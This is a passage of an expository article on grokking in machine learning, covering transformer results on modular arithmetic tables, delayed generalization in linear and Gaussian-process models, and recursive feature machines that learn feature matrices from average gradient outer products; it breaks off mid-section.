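# Grokking in kernel machines that learn features from gradient outer products

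## Modular arithmetic, grokking and kernel machines

Grokking is a pattern in how some machine-learning models train. A model fits its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on unseen examples. After a long period of further training with no apparent change, its accuracy on the unseen examples jumps to nearly 100%. Researchers first studied this in neural networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed modulus, as on a clock face.

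*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole et al., 2024) reported the same jump in kernel machines. A kernel machine is an older, simpler predictor with no layers of weights. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. Mallinar and colleagues fitted theirs without gradient descent, which trains nearly every neural network by repeated small adjustments that reduce its error. Between fits, they changed the similarity measure, using the gradients of the last fit to decide which combinations of input coordinates should count for more. How much this result weakens explanations of grokking based on neural networks depends a good deal on the details of the task and the kernel.

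### The 2022 discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the blanks of an operation table. Rows stand for a first number a, columns for a second number b, and the cell holds the answer, for instance a + b modulo p. This is the addition table modulo 5 with nine cells left blank:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
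|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | · | 2 | · | 4 |
| **1** | · | 2 | 3 | 4 | · |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | · | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | · | 4 | 0 | · | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | · | 1 | 2 | · |

The model trains on the filled cells and has to predict the blank ones. The training fraction is the share of all cells used for training, here 16 of 25. Power and colleagues picked the training cells at random and mostly used p = 97, so their addition table had 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Their division table had 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells because it had no column for division by zero.

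Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings, and fewer than 5,000 training cells, so it had ample capacity to memorize them. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the remaining cells barely moved from chance (about 1%) before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000, after roughly a thousand times as many steps as training accuracy had taken.

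The loss on the unseen cells, a continuous measure of error, rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it came down again. The usual practice of stopping once held-out loss no longer improves would have ended the run at the start.

The delay before generalization depends heavily on the training fraction. Power and colleagues measured this on the table for combining two permutations of five objects. With 25–30% of the table in training, removing one more percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the delay five to eight times longer. The time needed to fit the training cells hardly changed over the same range. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. When the network had too little data, it did not generalize within any training budget they tried. *Grokking modular arithmetic*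 (Gromov, 2023) also describes a minimum amount of data that varies by task. Power and colleagues' transformer never generalized on some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it could not fill in the remaining cells even after memorizing 95% of the table.

Grokking therefore occurs in a band of training fractions just above the minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, warns against using the word for every late improvement in a validation curve, so here it means only that test accuracy (accuracy on cells outside the training set) rises sharply well after training accuracy has reached 100%, and not before.

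Another 2022 finding that matters for the kernel work is that weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights toward zero, more than halved the amount of data the transformer needed compared with most other changes to the training recipe. Several later explanations of grokking rely on weight decay, but grokking can also occur without it. Power and colleagues switched it off in the million-step division run to show how late generalization can start.

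### Numbers as bare symbols

The transformer received each number as a separate token, with nothing to mark 4 as the neighbour of 5, so it could learn the order of the numbers only from the table itself. Some tables are therefore the same problem with different labels. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Replacing each number by its exponent turns the multiplication 2 × 4 = 3 into the addition 1 + 2 = 3. In the same way, for every prime p, multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the labels shuffled. The two are equivalent for a learner that starts from bare symbols, and Power and colleagues did find that subtraction and division need about the same amount of data.

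Kernel machines need vectors rather than tokens, and the standard choice keeps the numbers just as anonymous. In a one-hot encoding the number a becomes a list of p coordinates, all zero except for a 1 in position a, counting from zero. The input for a pair is the list for a followed by the list for b. Mallinar and colleagues illustrate it with 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3:

- input, six coordinates: (0 1 0 | 0 0 1), where the first half encodes 1 and the second half encodes 2;
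- label, three coordinates: (1 0 0), which encodes 0.

A predictor for this task outputs p scores, one per possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest score. For p = 61, the modulus in most of the kernel experiments, there are 122 input coordinates, 61 outputs and 3,721 pairs in the full addition table.

### Why smoothness is no guide

Most general-purpose learning methods work because the function they are learning is smooth, meaning that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Even nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the closest training example, learns a smooth function given enough data.

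That idea does not work on the one-hot table, because two different one-hot lists always differ in exactly two coordinates. This makes 3 as far from 4 as it is from 40. The distance between two pairs depends only on how many operands they share. Pairs that share one operand are √2 apart, and pairs that share none are 2 apart.

Nearest neighbours does worse than random guessing on this task. The blank in row 2, column 2 of the table above should be 4. Its closest training examples are the other cells of row 2 and column 2, which hold 2, 3, 0 and 1. None of them can be a 4, because each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of an addition table. The other 4s are at (0,4), (1,3), (3,1) and (4,0), all as far from (2,2) as any pair can be. The same is true of every blank cell, so nearest neighbours gets them all wrong.

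A table can be completed in many ways, and Mallinar and colleagues say that no simple bias like smoothness is known to pick out the right one. They consider some recent work on margin maximization promising but unfinished. Margin maximization is the tendency of training to separate the right answer from the others by as much as possible.

### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives a similarity score to two inputs. With training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a kernel machine predicts

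$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i).$$

Fitting f means choosing the weights α. If K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs and y contains their labels, then α = K⁻¹y makes f match every training label exactly, as long as K is invertible. This is called ridgeless regression because it omits the "ridge", a penalty in the more common version that keeps the weights small but allows some error on the training data. A model with p outputs has p sets of weights, all computed from the same K.

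A kernel machine can reproduce its training labels exactly and still predict new data well. *Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) studied this in ridgeless kernel regression, using pairs of handwritten digits among other data. Similar digit images tend to have similar labels.

The grokking experiments use two kernels. The quadratic kernel squares the inner product of the two inputs, and the Gaussian kernel decays with their squared distance:

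$$k_{\text{quad}}(x,x') = (x^\top x')^2, \qquad k_{\text{Gauss}}(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{L}\right).$$

The bandwidth L sets how fast the similarity falls off, and Mallinar and colleagues use L = 2.5. On one-hot pairs, both kernels depend only on the number of shared operands. The quadratic kernel gives 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one operand and 0 for pairs that share none. For the same three cases, the Gaussian kernel gives 1, about 0.45 and about 0.20.

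A tiny example is enough to show the trouble. Take addition modulo 3 and train the quadratic kernel on just two cells, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. The two training pairs share an operand, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the answer "0", the labels are (1, 0) and the weights are 4/15 and −1/15. For the answer "1", the weights are −1/15 and 4/15, and for "2", which does not occur in the training pairs, they are zero. The machine fits both training cells exactly. The test pair 1 + 1 shares no operand with the first training pair and one with the second, so its scores are −1/15 for "0", 4/15 for "1" and 0 for "2". The machine therefore outputs 1, but the correct answer is 2.

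More training data does not change this mechanism. For a pair (a, b) outside the training set, the score of each answer is the sum of a term that depends only on a, a term that depends only on b and, for the Gaussian kernel, a constant. Roughly, the term for a is higher for answers that occur among the training cells of row a. The correct answer never occurs there, because its only cell in that row is the one being predicted, and the same holds for column b. The correct answer therefore tends to get a low score. In the slides for their conference talk on *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) state that standard kernels do not generalize on this task.

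*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem in the same direction. It covers kernel methods that behave identically when someone shuffles the names of the operands and the answers, which includes counting shared operands. For such a method, learning addition is exactly as hard as learning every shuffled version of the addition table. The theorem shows that the method's average squared error stays at least half that of a predictor which always outputs zero, unless it trains on at least some constant fraction of all pairs. It does not say how large that fraction is, so it does not directly rule out success with half the table. It also does not bound accuracy, since a predictor with large squared error can still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a matching bound on accuracy as an open problem.

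Their definition of a kernel method requires choosing the kernel before seeing the data, so training adjusts only the weights α. Without this condition, they note, any trained predictor Ψ, including a neural network, would count as a kernel method, because it gives a kernel Ψ(x)Ψ(x′) that depends on the training data. An ordinary kernel machine therefore cannot learn features, that is, find out from the data which combinations of input coordinates matter and give them more weight. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) cites proofs that, on some problems, kernel methods need more data than neural networks because of this.

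Both kernels can use learned features through a feature matrix M. The quadratic kernel becomes (xᵀMx′)², and the Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′). If M is the identity, these are the ordinary kernels. Other choices of M can stretch some input directions, shrink others and mix coordinates, so that two pairs with no operand in common may still be similar. On the table modulo 5, a useful M would have to bring (2,2) close to (1,3).

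### Fourier transforms and circulant matrices

The matrices M that do this for modular arithmetic have a particular striped form, and describing it takes two standard pieces of mathematics.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a mixture of waves. Let ω = exp(−2πi/p), the complex number one p-th of the way (clockwise) round the unit circle. The transform of a vector u is Fu, where F is the p × p matrix with entries

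$$F_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\,\omega^{jk}, \qquad j,k = 0,\dots,p-1.$$

Going p steps round the circle leads back to the start, so ωᵖ = 1 and exponents of ω behave like numbers modulo p. The one-hot list for a becomes the wave (1, ωᵃ, ω²ᵃ, …)/√p, and multiplying the waves for a and b entry by entry adds their exponents. The Fourier multiplication algorithm uses this to compute modular sums.

A circulant matrix is a square matrix in which every row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. If the rows move to the left instead, the result is a (wrapped) Hankel matrix. With first row (5, 1, 2):

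$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

C is constant along its wrapped diagonals, so each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers modulo 3. H is constant along its wrapped anti-diagonals, so each entry depends only on their sum modulo 3. The table of a − b modulo p is a circulant matrix and the table of a + b modulo p is a Hankel matrix, which makes it less surprising that such matrices turn up. Like Mallinar and colleagues, I use "circulant" for both kinds from here on unless the difference matters.

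The Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix in the strict sense, as *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) explains. This means that a circulant matrix applied to one of the waves returns the same wave times a number. For C above, let w³ = 1 and let v be the wave (1, w, w²). The first entry of Cv is λ = 5 + w + 2w², the second is 2 + 5w + w² = wλ, and the third is w²λ, so Cv = λv. The three possible values of w give three waves. Other circulant matrices have different values of λ but the same waves, so one transform F diagonalizes them all. For a Hankel matrix H, Hv is instead λ times the wave that runs the opposite way round the circle.

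### The open question in 2022

The transformers of 2022 differed from an ordinary kernel machine in three ways: they were neural networks, they trained by gradient descent, and they could learn features. The jump in test accuracy could therefore be a property of neural networks, of gradient descent, or of feature learning by any means. An ordinary ridgeless kernel machine can't be used to separate these explanations, because it reaches 100% training accuracy in a single solve and has no later stage of training in which test accuracy could rise. One could separate them with a kernel machine that updates its M from the data over many rounds, with no gradient descent on any weights. If its test accuracy also stayed near zero for a while and then rose sharply, neither a neural network nor gradient descent would be necessary for the jump.

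## Grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, from 2023

In 2023, a year before the work on kernel machines, two groups had already reported late generalization in models other than neural networks, both using linear models. In most of these earlier cases, unlike in modular arithmetic, the model has useful inputs from the start, and test accuracy stays low only until some unhelpful part of the weights has shrunk.

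### Linear regression with two training examples

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for grokking in linear regression, Gaussian processes (kernel machines that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions) and Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. They counted a run as grokking when validation error became low a non-trivial number of epochs (passes through the data) after training error became similarly low. They accepted gradual as well as sharp rises in validation accuracy, and some of their runs ended below 100%, so their standard is looser than the one used here.

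Linear regression met even this standard only in a contrived setting. The task was to tell whether a number x is positive. The model had two training examples and four inputs, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), although x alone is enough. Miller and colleagues set the starting weight on x to 0.0005 and the other three to 0.9, then trained with gradient descent and weight decay. The model soon fitted its two examples with the wrong weights. Its validation accuracy was well below its training accuracy between about epoch 20 and epoch 1,000, and close to it by about epoch 2,000.

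During training, the weights on the three extra inputs shrank. When Miller and colleagues removed weight decay, they saw no grokking in 1,000,000 epochs. When they put all the starting weight on x, the delay disappeared. They acknowledge that they needed a very specific setting, but argue that grokking doesn't appear under normal circumstances anyway. That argument is fair if the question is only whether linear regression can grok.

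They attribute grokking to training that minimizes error plus complexity, where complexity here means the size of the weights. If large weights that fit the data lie close to the starting point, the model reaches those first, and the complexity penalty then slowly moves it toward smaller weights that generalize. They expect this to be possible in any model whose training trades error against complexity, but do not claim it is the only route to grokking.

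### A delay that can be calculated

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a delay in a linear model with no weight decay and no lopsided start, and worked out how long it lasts. A fixed "teacher" vector T labels each input x with the number T·x, and a "student" vector S has to recover T from n labelled examples. Each input is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With D = S − T, the two losses are

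$$L_{\text{train}} = D^\top \Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = D^\top D, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

Σ is the covariance of the training inputs. The test loss has the population covariance in place of Σ, but that is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The two differ because a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others by chance.

When gradient descent minimizes the training loss with a small step size η, the part of D along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue ν shrinks as exp(−2ηνt). Its contribution is proportional to ν exp(−4ηνt) in the training loss and to exp(−4ηνt) in the test loss. In directions where the training inputs barely vary, ν is small, so an error adds almost nothing to the training loss and gradient descent corrects it slowly, but the error counts in full in the test loss.

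The spread of the eigenvalues depends on the ratio γ = d/n. For large d and n they lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², a standard result about random matrices. At γ = 0.1 they range from 0.47 to 1.7, and the student learns all directions at similar speeds. At γ = 0.9 they range from 0.003 to 3.8. If there are fewer examples than input coordinates (γ > 1), some eigenvalues are exactly zero. Gradient descent never corrects the error in those directions, so the test loss stalls at 1 − 1/γ of its starting value.

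A regression model outputs a number, so it has no natural accuracy. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. For γ < 1, the time between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is then roughly

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt{\gamma})\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2}.$$

With η = 0.01 this gives about 700 steps at γ = 0.5 and about 56,000 at γ = 0.9, and the number grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula is exact only as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0.001, the value in the paper's experiments, the fuller expressions for γ = 0.9 put the training accuracy crossing near step 2,400 and the test accuracy crossing near step 25,000, still about ten times later.

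### A smooth loss and a sharp accuracy

In this model the accuracy depends only on the loss L and the threshold. The prediction errors follow a normal distribution with variance L, so the share of them within the threshold is

$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf is the standard function for the probability that a normal variable falls within a given distance of its mean. An invented run shows what this does to a learning curve. Let ε = 0.001, let both losses fall tenfold every 1,000 steps, and let the training loss always be a hundredth of the test loss.

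| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 68% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100% | 99.8% |

On a logarithmic scale both losses are straight lines, with no sudden change. The accuracies still look like a mild case of grokking, because the test loss falls below the threshold 2,000 steps after the training loss does. When the accuracies jump also depends on the experimenter's choice of the threshold ε. With ε = 0.00001, both would rise 2,000 steps later in the same run.

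Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a change from memorizing to understanding. In their equations, starting the student with larger weights has the same effect as choosing a smaller ε.

Accuracy on modular arithmetic also has a threshold, since a prediction counts as correct only once the right answer has the highest score. The broader claim that emergent abilities are a "mirage" rests on the same point about metrics. But a threshold alone can explain grokking only if the test loss falls smoothly throughout training. Without weight decay, the test loss in Levi and colleagues' model can only fall. Two other results don't meet this condition. In the million-step division run of 2022, the test loss rose until about step 100,000. In Mallinar and colleagues' kernel experiments of 2024, it stayed flat at first while the features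 were already changing, and the training loss was zero throughout.

### A proof for ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in ridge regression, here meaning linear regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Their model predicts θ·φ(x), where φ is a fixed map from each input to m features. The m weights θ start at random values and are learned from n < m examples.

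The proof splits θ into two components. One lies in the span of the training examples' feature vectors, and the training error quickly pulls it to values that fit the data. The other is perpendicular to all of those vectors, so the training error has no effect on it. Only weight decay, with strength λ, changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. Until this component has decayed, what remains of its random initial value worsens predictions on new data without affecting those on the training data.

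Xu and colleagues bound both times. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is at most ε. For normally distributed features of variance 1/m and starting weights of variance σ²,

$$t_1 \le \frac{n \ln(14 m\sigma^2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta s}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\big((m-n)\sigma^2/(8m\varepsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda},$$

where s is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the sum of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training examples. Their standard experiment used n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, σ² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. There s is about 0.47, so the training loss is below 0.01 for good after at most about 1,500 steps, and the test loss stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Making λ ten times smaller moves the second figure to about 120,000 and leaves the first where it is. The delay can therefore be as long as one likes. In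 their experiments, the measured times changed with λ, n and the size of the starting weights much as the bounds predict.

Miller and colleagues' linear regression fits this account. It had four weights and two examples, which left two directions in weight space that only weight decay could change. Without weight decay, it did not grok.

The theorem also requires enough examples for the test loss to fall eventually. A number of order b⁴‖θ\*‖⁴/ε² is sufficient, where θ\* contains the teacher's weights and b is the greatest length of φ(x). Since φ can be any fixed map, the theorem applies to the ordinary quadratic kernel, which is a linear model on products of input coordinates. For addition modulo p, the correct weights for one answer are 1 on each of the p operand pairs with that sum, so ‖θ\*‖² is about p. The sufficient number of examples is then of order p²/ε², while the whole table has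 p² cells. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this task, which is consistent with the failure of kernels that don't learn features on it. Late generalization of this kind requires fixed features that already suit the problem.

### Delays in linear classifiers

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai (2025) found that logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, can also show a delay when a plane can almost separate the training points from the origin.

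Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, traced delayed generalization to a single parameter, the bias, which shifts the classifier's boundary away from the origin. They chose data for which the best boundary passes through the origin. Gradient descent settles the boundary's direction early. After that, only the training points nearest the boundary still affect the bias, and if one class has more of these, the bias moves away from zero and stays nonzero. The boundary's distance from the origin is the bias divided by the length of the weight vector, which grows only with the logarithm of time, so the boundary moves back toward the origin very slowly.

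This delay depends on the choice of test points. In a square with sides of length 10, accuracy on test points from the same distribution as the training data reached 100% within about 100 epochs. On test points within 0.01 of the boundary, accuracy dipped partway through training and took about 100,000 epochs to reach 100%. This second test set differs from the training set by design, and in the revised version of the paper Das and colleagues write that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form".

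### Amplifying a feature that is already present

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model that comes closer to feature learning. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number a, and d coordinates of pure noise. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w^\top z,$$

where x₁ is the informative coordinate and z holds the noise. Because the weight on x₁ is a product, the gradient for u is proportional to v and the other way round. When both start small, both grow slowly.

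With n slightly larger than d, the noise coordinates alone are almost enough to fit the training labels, and the weights w do this quickly. The combined coefficient c = a·u·v grows from its starting value c₀ toward 1 much more slowly, and w shrinks in step with it. Without weight decay, the time to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2a(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{(1-c_0)\,\delta}{c_0\,(1-\delta)}, \qquad \gamma = d/n,$$

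where δ is the value of c that this accuracy requires. One of their settings has n = 400, d = 360 and a = 0.01, and 95% accuracy requires δ ≈ 0.83. The factor in front is then 500. A start at c₀ = 0.01 gives a delay of about 3,100 units of training time, and every further tenfold reduction of c₀ adds about 1,150.

Weight decay is unnecessary for this delay and can prevent generalization. In the same setting, the theory of Gning and Dohmatob implies that any weight decay above about 0.00017 permanently keeps test accuracy below 95%, because the penalty keeps c below the value needed. In their experiment with a weight decay of 0.001, test accuracy never reached 95%. In their analysis, test accuracy stays at chance when d > n.

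The slow part of training here strengthens a useful feature, rather than only letting a leftover decay. But x₁ is a separate input coordinate from the start, so the model only has to increase the weight on it. Gning and Dohmatob deliberately left out the search for the feature, and name models that must discover their features as the next step.

### Gaussian processes that learn which inputs matter

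Miller and colleagues' Gaussian processes come nearest to the kernel machines of 2024. With a fixed kernel, a Gaussian process for regression makes the same average predictions as a kernel machine with a ridge penalty. In practice people also tune the kernel's own parameters to the data, and Miller and colleagues studied what happens during that tuning. Their kernel was

$$k(x,x') = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^\top \Theta^{-2}(x-x')\right),$$

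where Θ contains a length scale for each input coordinate and α is an overall size. Apart from constants, this is the Gaussian kernel of the previous section with Θ⁻² in place of the feature matrix M. A long length scale makes the kernel insensitive to its coordinate.

In the most informative experiment, each input had 40 coordinates. The label was the parity of the first three (whether the product of their signs was +1 or −1), and the other 37 were random noise. The Gaussian process fitted its training data first and generalized later. During training, the length scales of the 37 noise coordinates grew and those of the three relevant ones shrank. Training maximized a bound that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, and when Miller and colleagues removed the penalty, the grokking disappeared.

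They had less success showing that complexity falls as their explanation predicts. They found no clear relationship between the penalty and the jump, and the penalty's values at different times are not strictly comparable because it compares the fitted model with a prior that also changes during training. A simpler experiment, fitting a sine wave with two kernel parameters, gave a clearer result. Of three starting points, only the one with a good fit and high complexity led to grokking.

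Miller and colleagues also produced the delay on purpose by adding random bits to the inputs, which the model had to learn to ignore. They call this method concealment, and it builds on earlier work on neural networks that hid the true task among irrelevant inputs. They tried it on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, with 10 to 40 added bits. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits, with a correlation of 0.92 between the number of bits and the logarithm of the delay. They used a neural network with one hidden layer for these runs and did not test their non-neural models on modular arithmetic.

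On the parity task, the Gaussian process learned features in the sense of the previous section. It learned them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and every linear model in this section also relied on gradient descent or its continuous-time limit. The Gaussian process's version of M is diagonal, with one number per coordinate. On one-hot pairs, a diagonal M can give some values of a or b more weight than others, but it has no entries that link a value of a to a value of b. Such entries are needed to bring (2,2) close to (1,3) while keeping it away from pairs with other sums.

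## Recursive feature machines, 2022 to 2024

A recursive feature machine (RFM) is a kernel machine that learns a full feature matrix M, including the entries that link a value of a to a value of b. It fits an ordinary kernel machine, measures which small changes to the input affect the fitted output most, and fits again with a kernel that gives those changes more weight. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, and *Science* published a later version in 2024.

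### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked which patterns in the input a trained neural network relies on. One way to rank input coordinates is to change each one slightly and measure how much the prediction changes. For very small changes, the rate of change is the derivative of the prediction with respect to that coordinate. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines these derivatives in one matrix.

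Let f be a predictor with d input coordinates and c outputs, and let J(x) be the c × d matrix of its derivatives at x. Over n training inputs, the AGOP is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i), \qquad G_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{c} \frac{\partial f_\ell(x_i)}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial f_\ell(x_i)}{\partial x_k}.$$

A diagonal entry G_jj is the average squared effect of coordinate j on the outputs. It is zero if small changes to that coordinate have no effect on the outputs at the training points. An off-diagonal entry G_jk is positive if raising j and raising k tend to move the outputs in the same direction, and negative if they tend to move them in opposite directions. It is near zero if the two effects are unrelated.

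For example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ on three inputs has the gradient (2, −1, 0) everywhere, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate has twice the effect of the second, so its diagonal entry is four times as large. These two coordinates have opposite effects, and the third has none. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) compare learning features this way to a "supervised" version of principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, while the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP are the directions in which the prediction varies most.

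Statisticians already used the expected gradient outer product, a close relative of the AGOP, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention an older estimator that also alternates between learning a function and learning its gradient. Their paper added a conjecture that neural networks learn features in much the same way, and a method for giving any differentiable predictor the same ability.

In modular arithmetic, no valid input lies between two one-hot lists, so the derivative at a training pair depends on the values the fitted kernel machine takes around that pair. The AGOP therefore describes a particular fit. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the task itself has no unique "true" AGOP to compare it with.

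### Two kernels with M inserted

With M inserted, the two kernels are (xᵀMx′)² and exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L). Both follow Radhakrishnan and colleagues' general method of multiplying both inputs by the square root of M and then applying the ordinary kernel.

If M is the matrix G above, the squared distance in the Gaussian kernel becomes (2Δ₁ − Δ₂)², where Δ is the difference between the inputs. Two inputs that differ by (1, 2, 7) are then at distance zero, and f gives them the same value. The off-diagonal entries make this possible, since with only the diagonal of G the squared distance would be 4Δ₁² + Δ₂² = 8.

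The overall size of M doesn't affect the quadratic kernel's predictions, since doubling M multiplies every similarity by four and divides the fitted weights by four. For the Gaussian kernel, doubling M has the same effect as halving the bandwidth L.

### The loop

Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their one-hot labels in a matrix Y, the RFM proceeds as follows.

1. Set M₀ to the identity matrix.
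2. Compute the n × n matrix K of similarities between training inputs under the current Mₜ, and solve α = K⁻¹Y exactly. This gives a predictor fₜ that matches every training label.
3. Compute the derivatives of fₜ at each training input and average them into the AGOP, G.
4. Set Mₜ₊₁ = Gˢ, with s = 1/2, and go back to step 2.

For half of the addition table modulo 61, K is a 1,860 × 1,860 matrix and M is 122 × 122. Mallinar and colleagues computed the fits with ordinary numerical software on a standard processor.

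Step 4 raises the eigenvalues of G to the power s and keeps its eigenvectors. With s = 1/2, a direction with 100 times the eigenvalue of another gets only 10 times its weight in M, so each round sharpens the features less abruptly. The 2022 algorithm set M equal to G and used the Laplace kernel, which decays with distance instead of squared distance. Beaglehole and colleagues give 1/4 and 1/2 as the usual choices, but they multiply the inputs by the matrix itself instead of its square root. Their 1/4 therefore corresponds to s = 1/2 here, and their 1/2 to s = 1, as in the 2022 algorithm.

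The derivatives in step 3 have simple formulas. For a single output they are

$$\nabla f_{\text{quad}}(x) = 2\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x^\top M x_i)\,M x_i, \qquad \nabla f_{\text{Gauss}}(x) = -\frac{2}{L}\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i;M)\,M(x-x_i).$$

The predictor's gradient is M times some vector, so if M gives a direction zero weight, the next average gradient outer product (AGOP) does too, and the direction never comes back. The identity matrix is therefore a safe starting point, since it weights all directions equally. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) describes this choice as imposing no prior structure on the features.

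One round is short enough to do by hand on the two training cells used earlier, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 modulo 3. The first fit with the quadratic kernel gave weights of 4/15 and −1/15. Only three of the six input coordinates are ever 1 in these two cells: "first operand is 0", "second operand is 0" and "second operand is 1". On those three, in that order, the AGOP and the new feature matrix are

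$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.94 & 0.47 & 0.47 \\ 0.47 & 0.76 & -0.28 \\ 0.47 & -0.28 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1 = G^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.79 & 0.40 & 0.40 \\ 0.40 & 0.71 & -0.31 \\ 0.40 & -0.31 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix},$$

and all other entries are zero. The negative entry links the two values of the second operand. Raising "second operand is 0" raises the score of the answer 0 and lowers that of the answer 1, and raising "second operand is 1" does the reverse. The values that never occurred in training have lost all their weight for good. Two cells are far too few to learn the table from, and the second fit still gives 1 as its answer to 1 + 1.

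### Which gradients the method uses

Gradient descent follows the derivatives of the training loss with respect to a model's weights. An RFM instead solves for its weights α in one step, differentiates the fitted predictor with respect to its inputs, and computes the next M directly from the result. It has no learning rate. The training loss is zero after every solve, so its gradient with respect to the weights is also zero and gradient descent would not change them.

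For this reason Radhakrishnan and colleagues call their method "backpropagation-free", and Mallinar and colleagues say it uses no gradient-based optimization. Both descriptions are accurate for the steps as written, although the loop as a whole might still approximately minimize some other objective.

### First results on ordinary data

RFMs were tested on tabular data before they were tested on arithmetic. On 121 tabular classification datasets, the 2022 version averaged 85.4% accuracy, against 83.8% for the same Laplace kernel with M left at the identity and 79.4% for neural networks. The RFM took 40 minutes for all 121 datasets, and the neural networks took five hours.

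A small image experiment came closer to grokking. Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 500 pictures of airplanes and 53 of trucks and added a small star to the upper left corner of each, white or black depending on the class. The RFM fitted its training images perfectly from the first round, but its accuracy on a balanced test set was only 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Test accuracy rose to 100% over further rounds, as M increasingly weighted the star's pixels. A neural network's test accuracy on the same task stayed near 80% after it had fitted the training data and later reached 99.4%.

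This resembles the Gaussian process that learned to ignore 37 noise coordinates. The star sits in a few fixed pixels, so the model only has to learn which individual coordinates matter, and the diagonal of M alone could capture that. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, every coordinate matters equally.

### Why the first fit fails on modular arithmetic

With M equal to the identity, both kernels only count shared operands. Write [a = a′] for 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. The quadratic kernel is then

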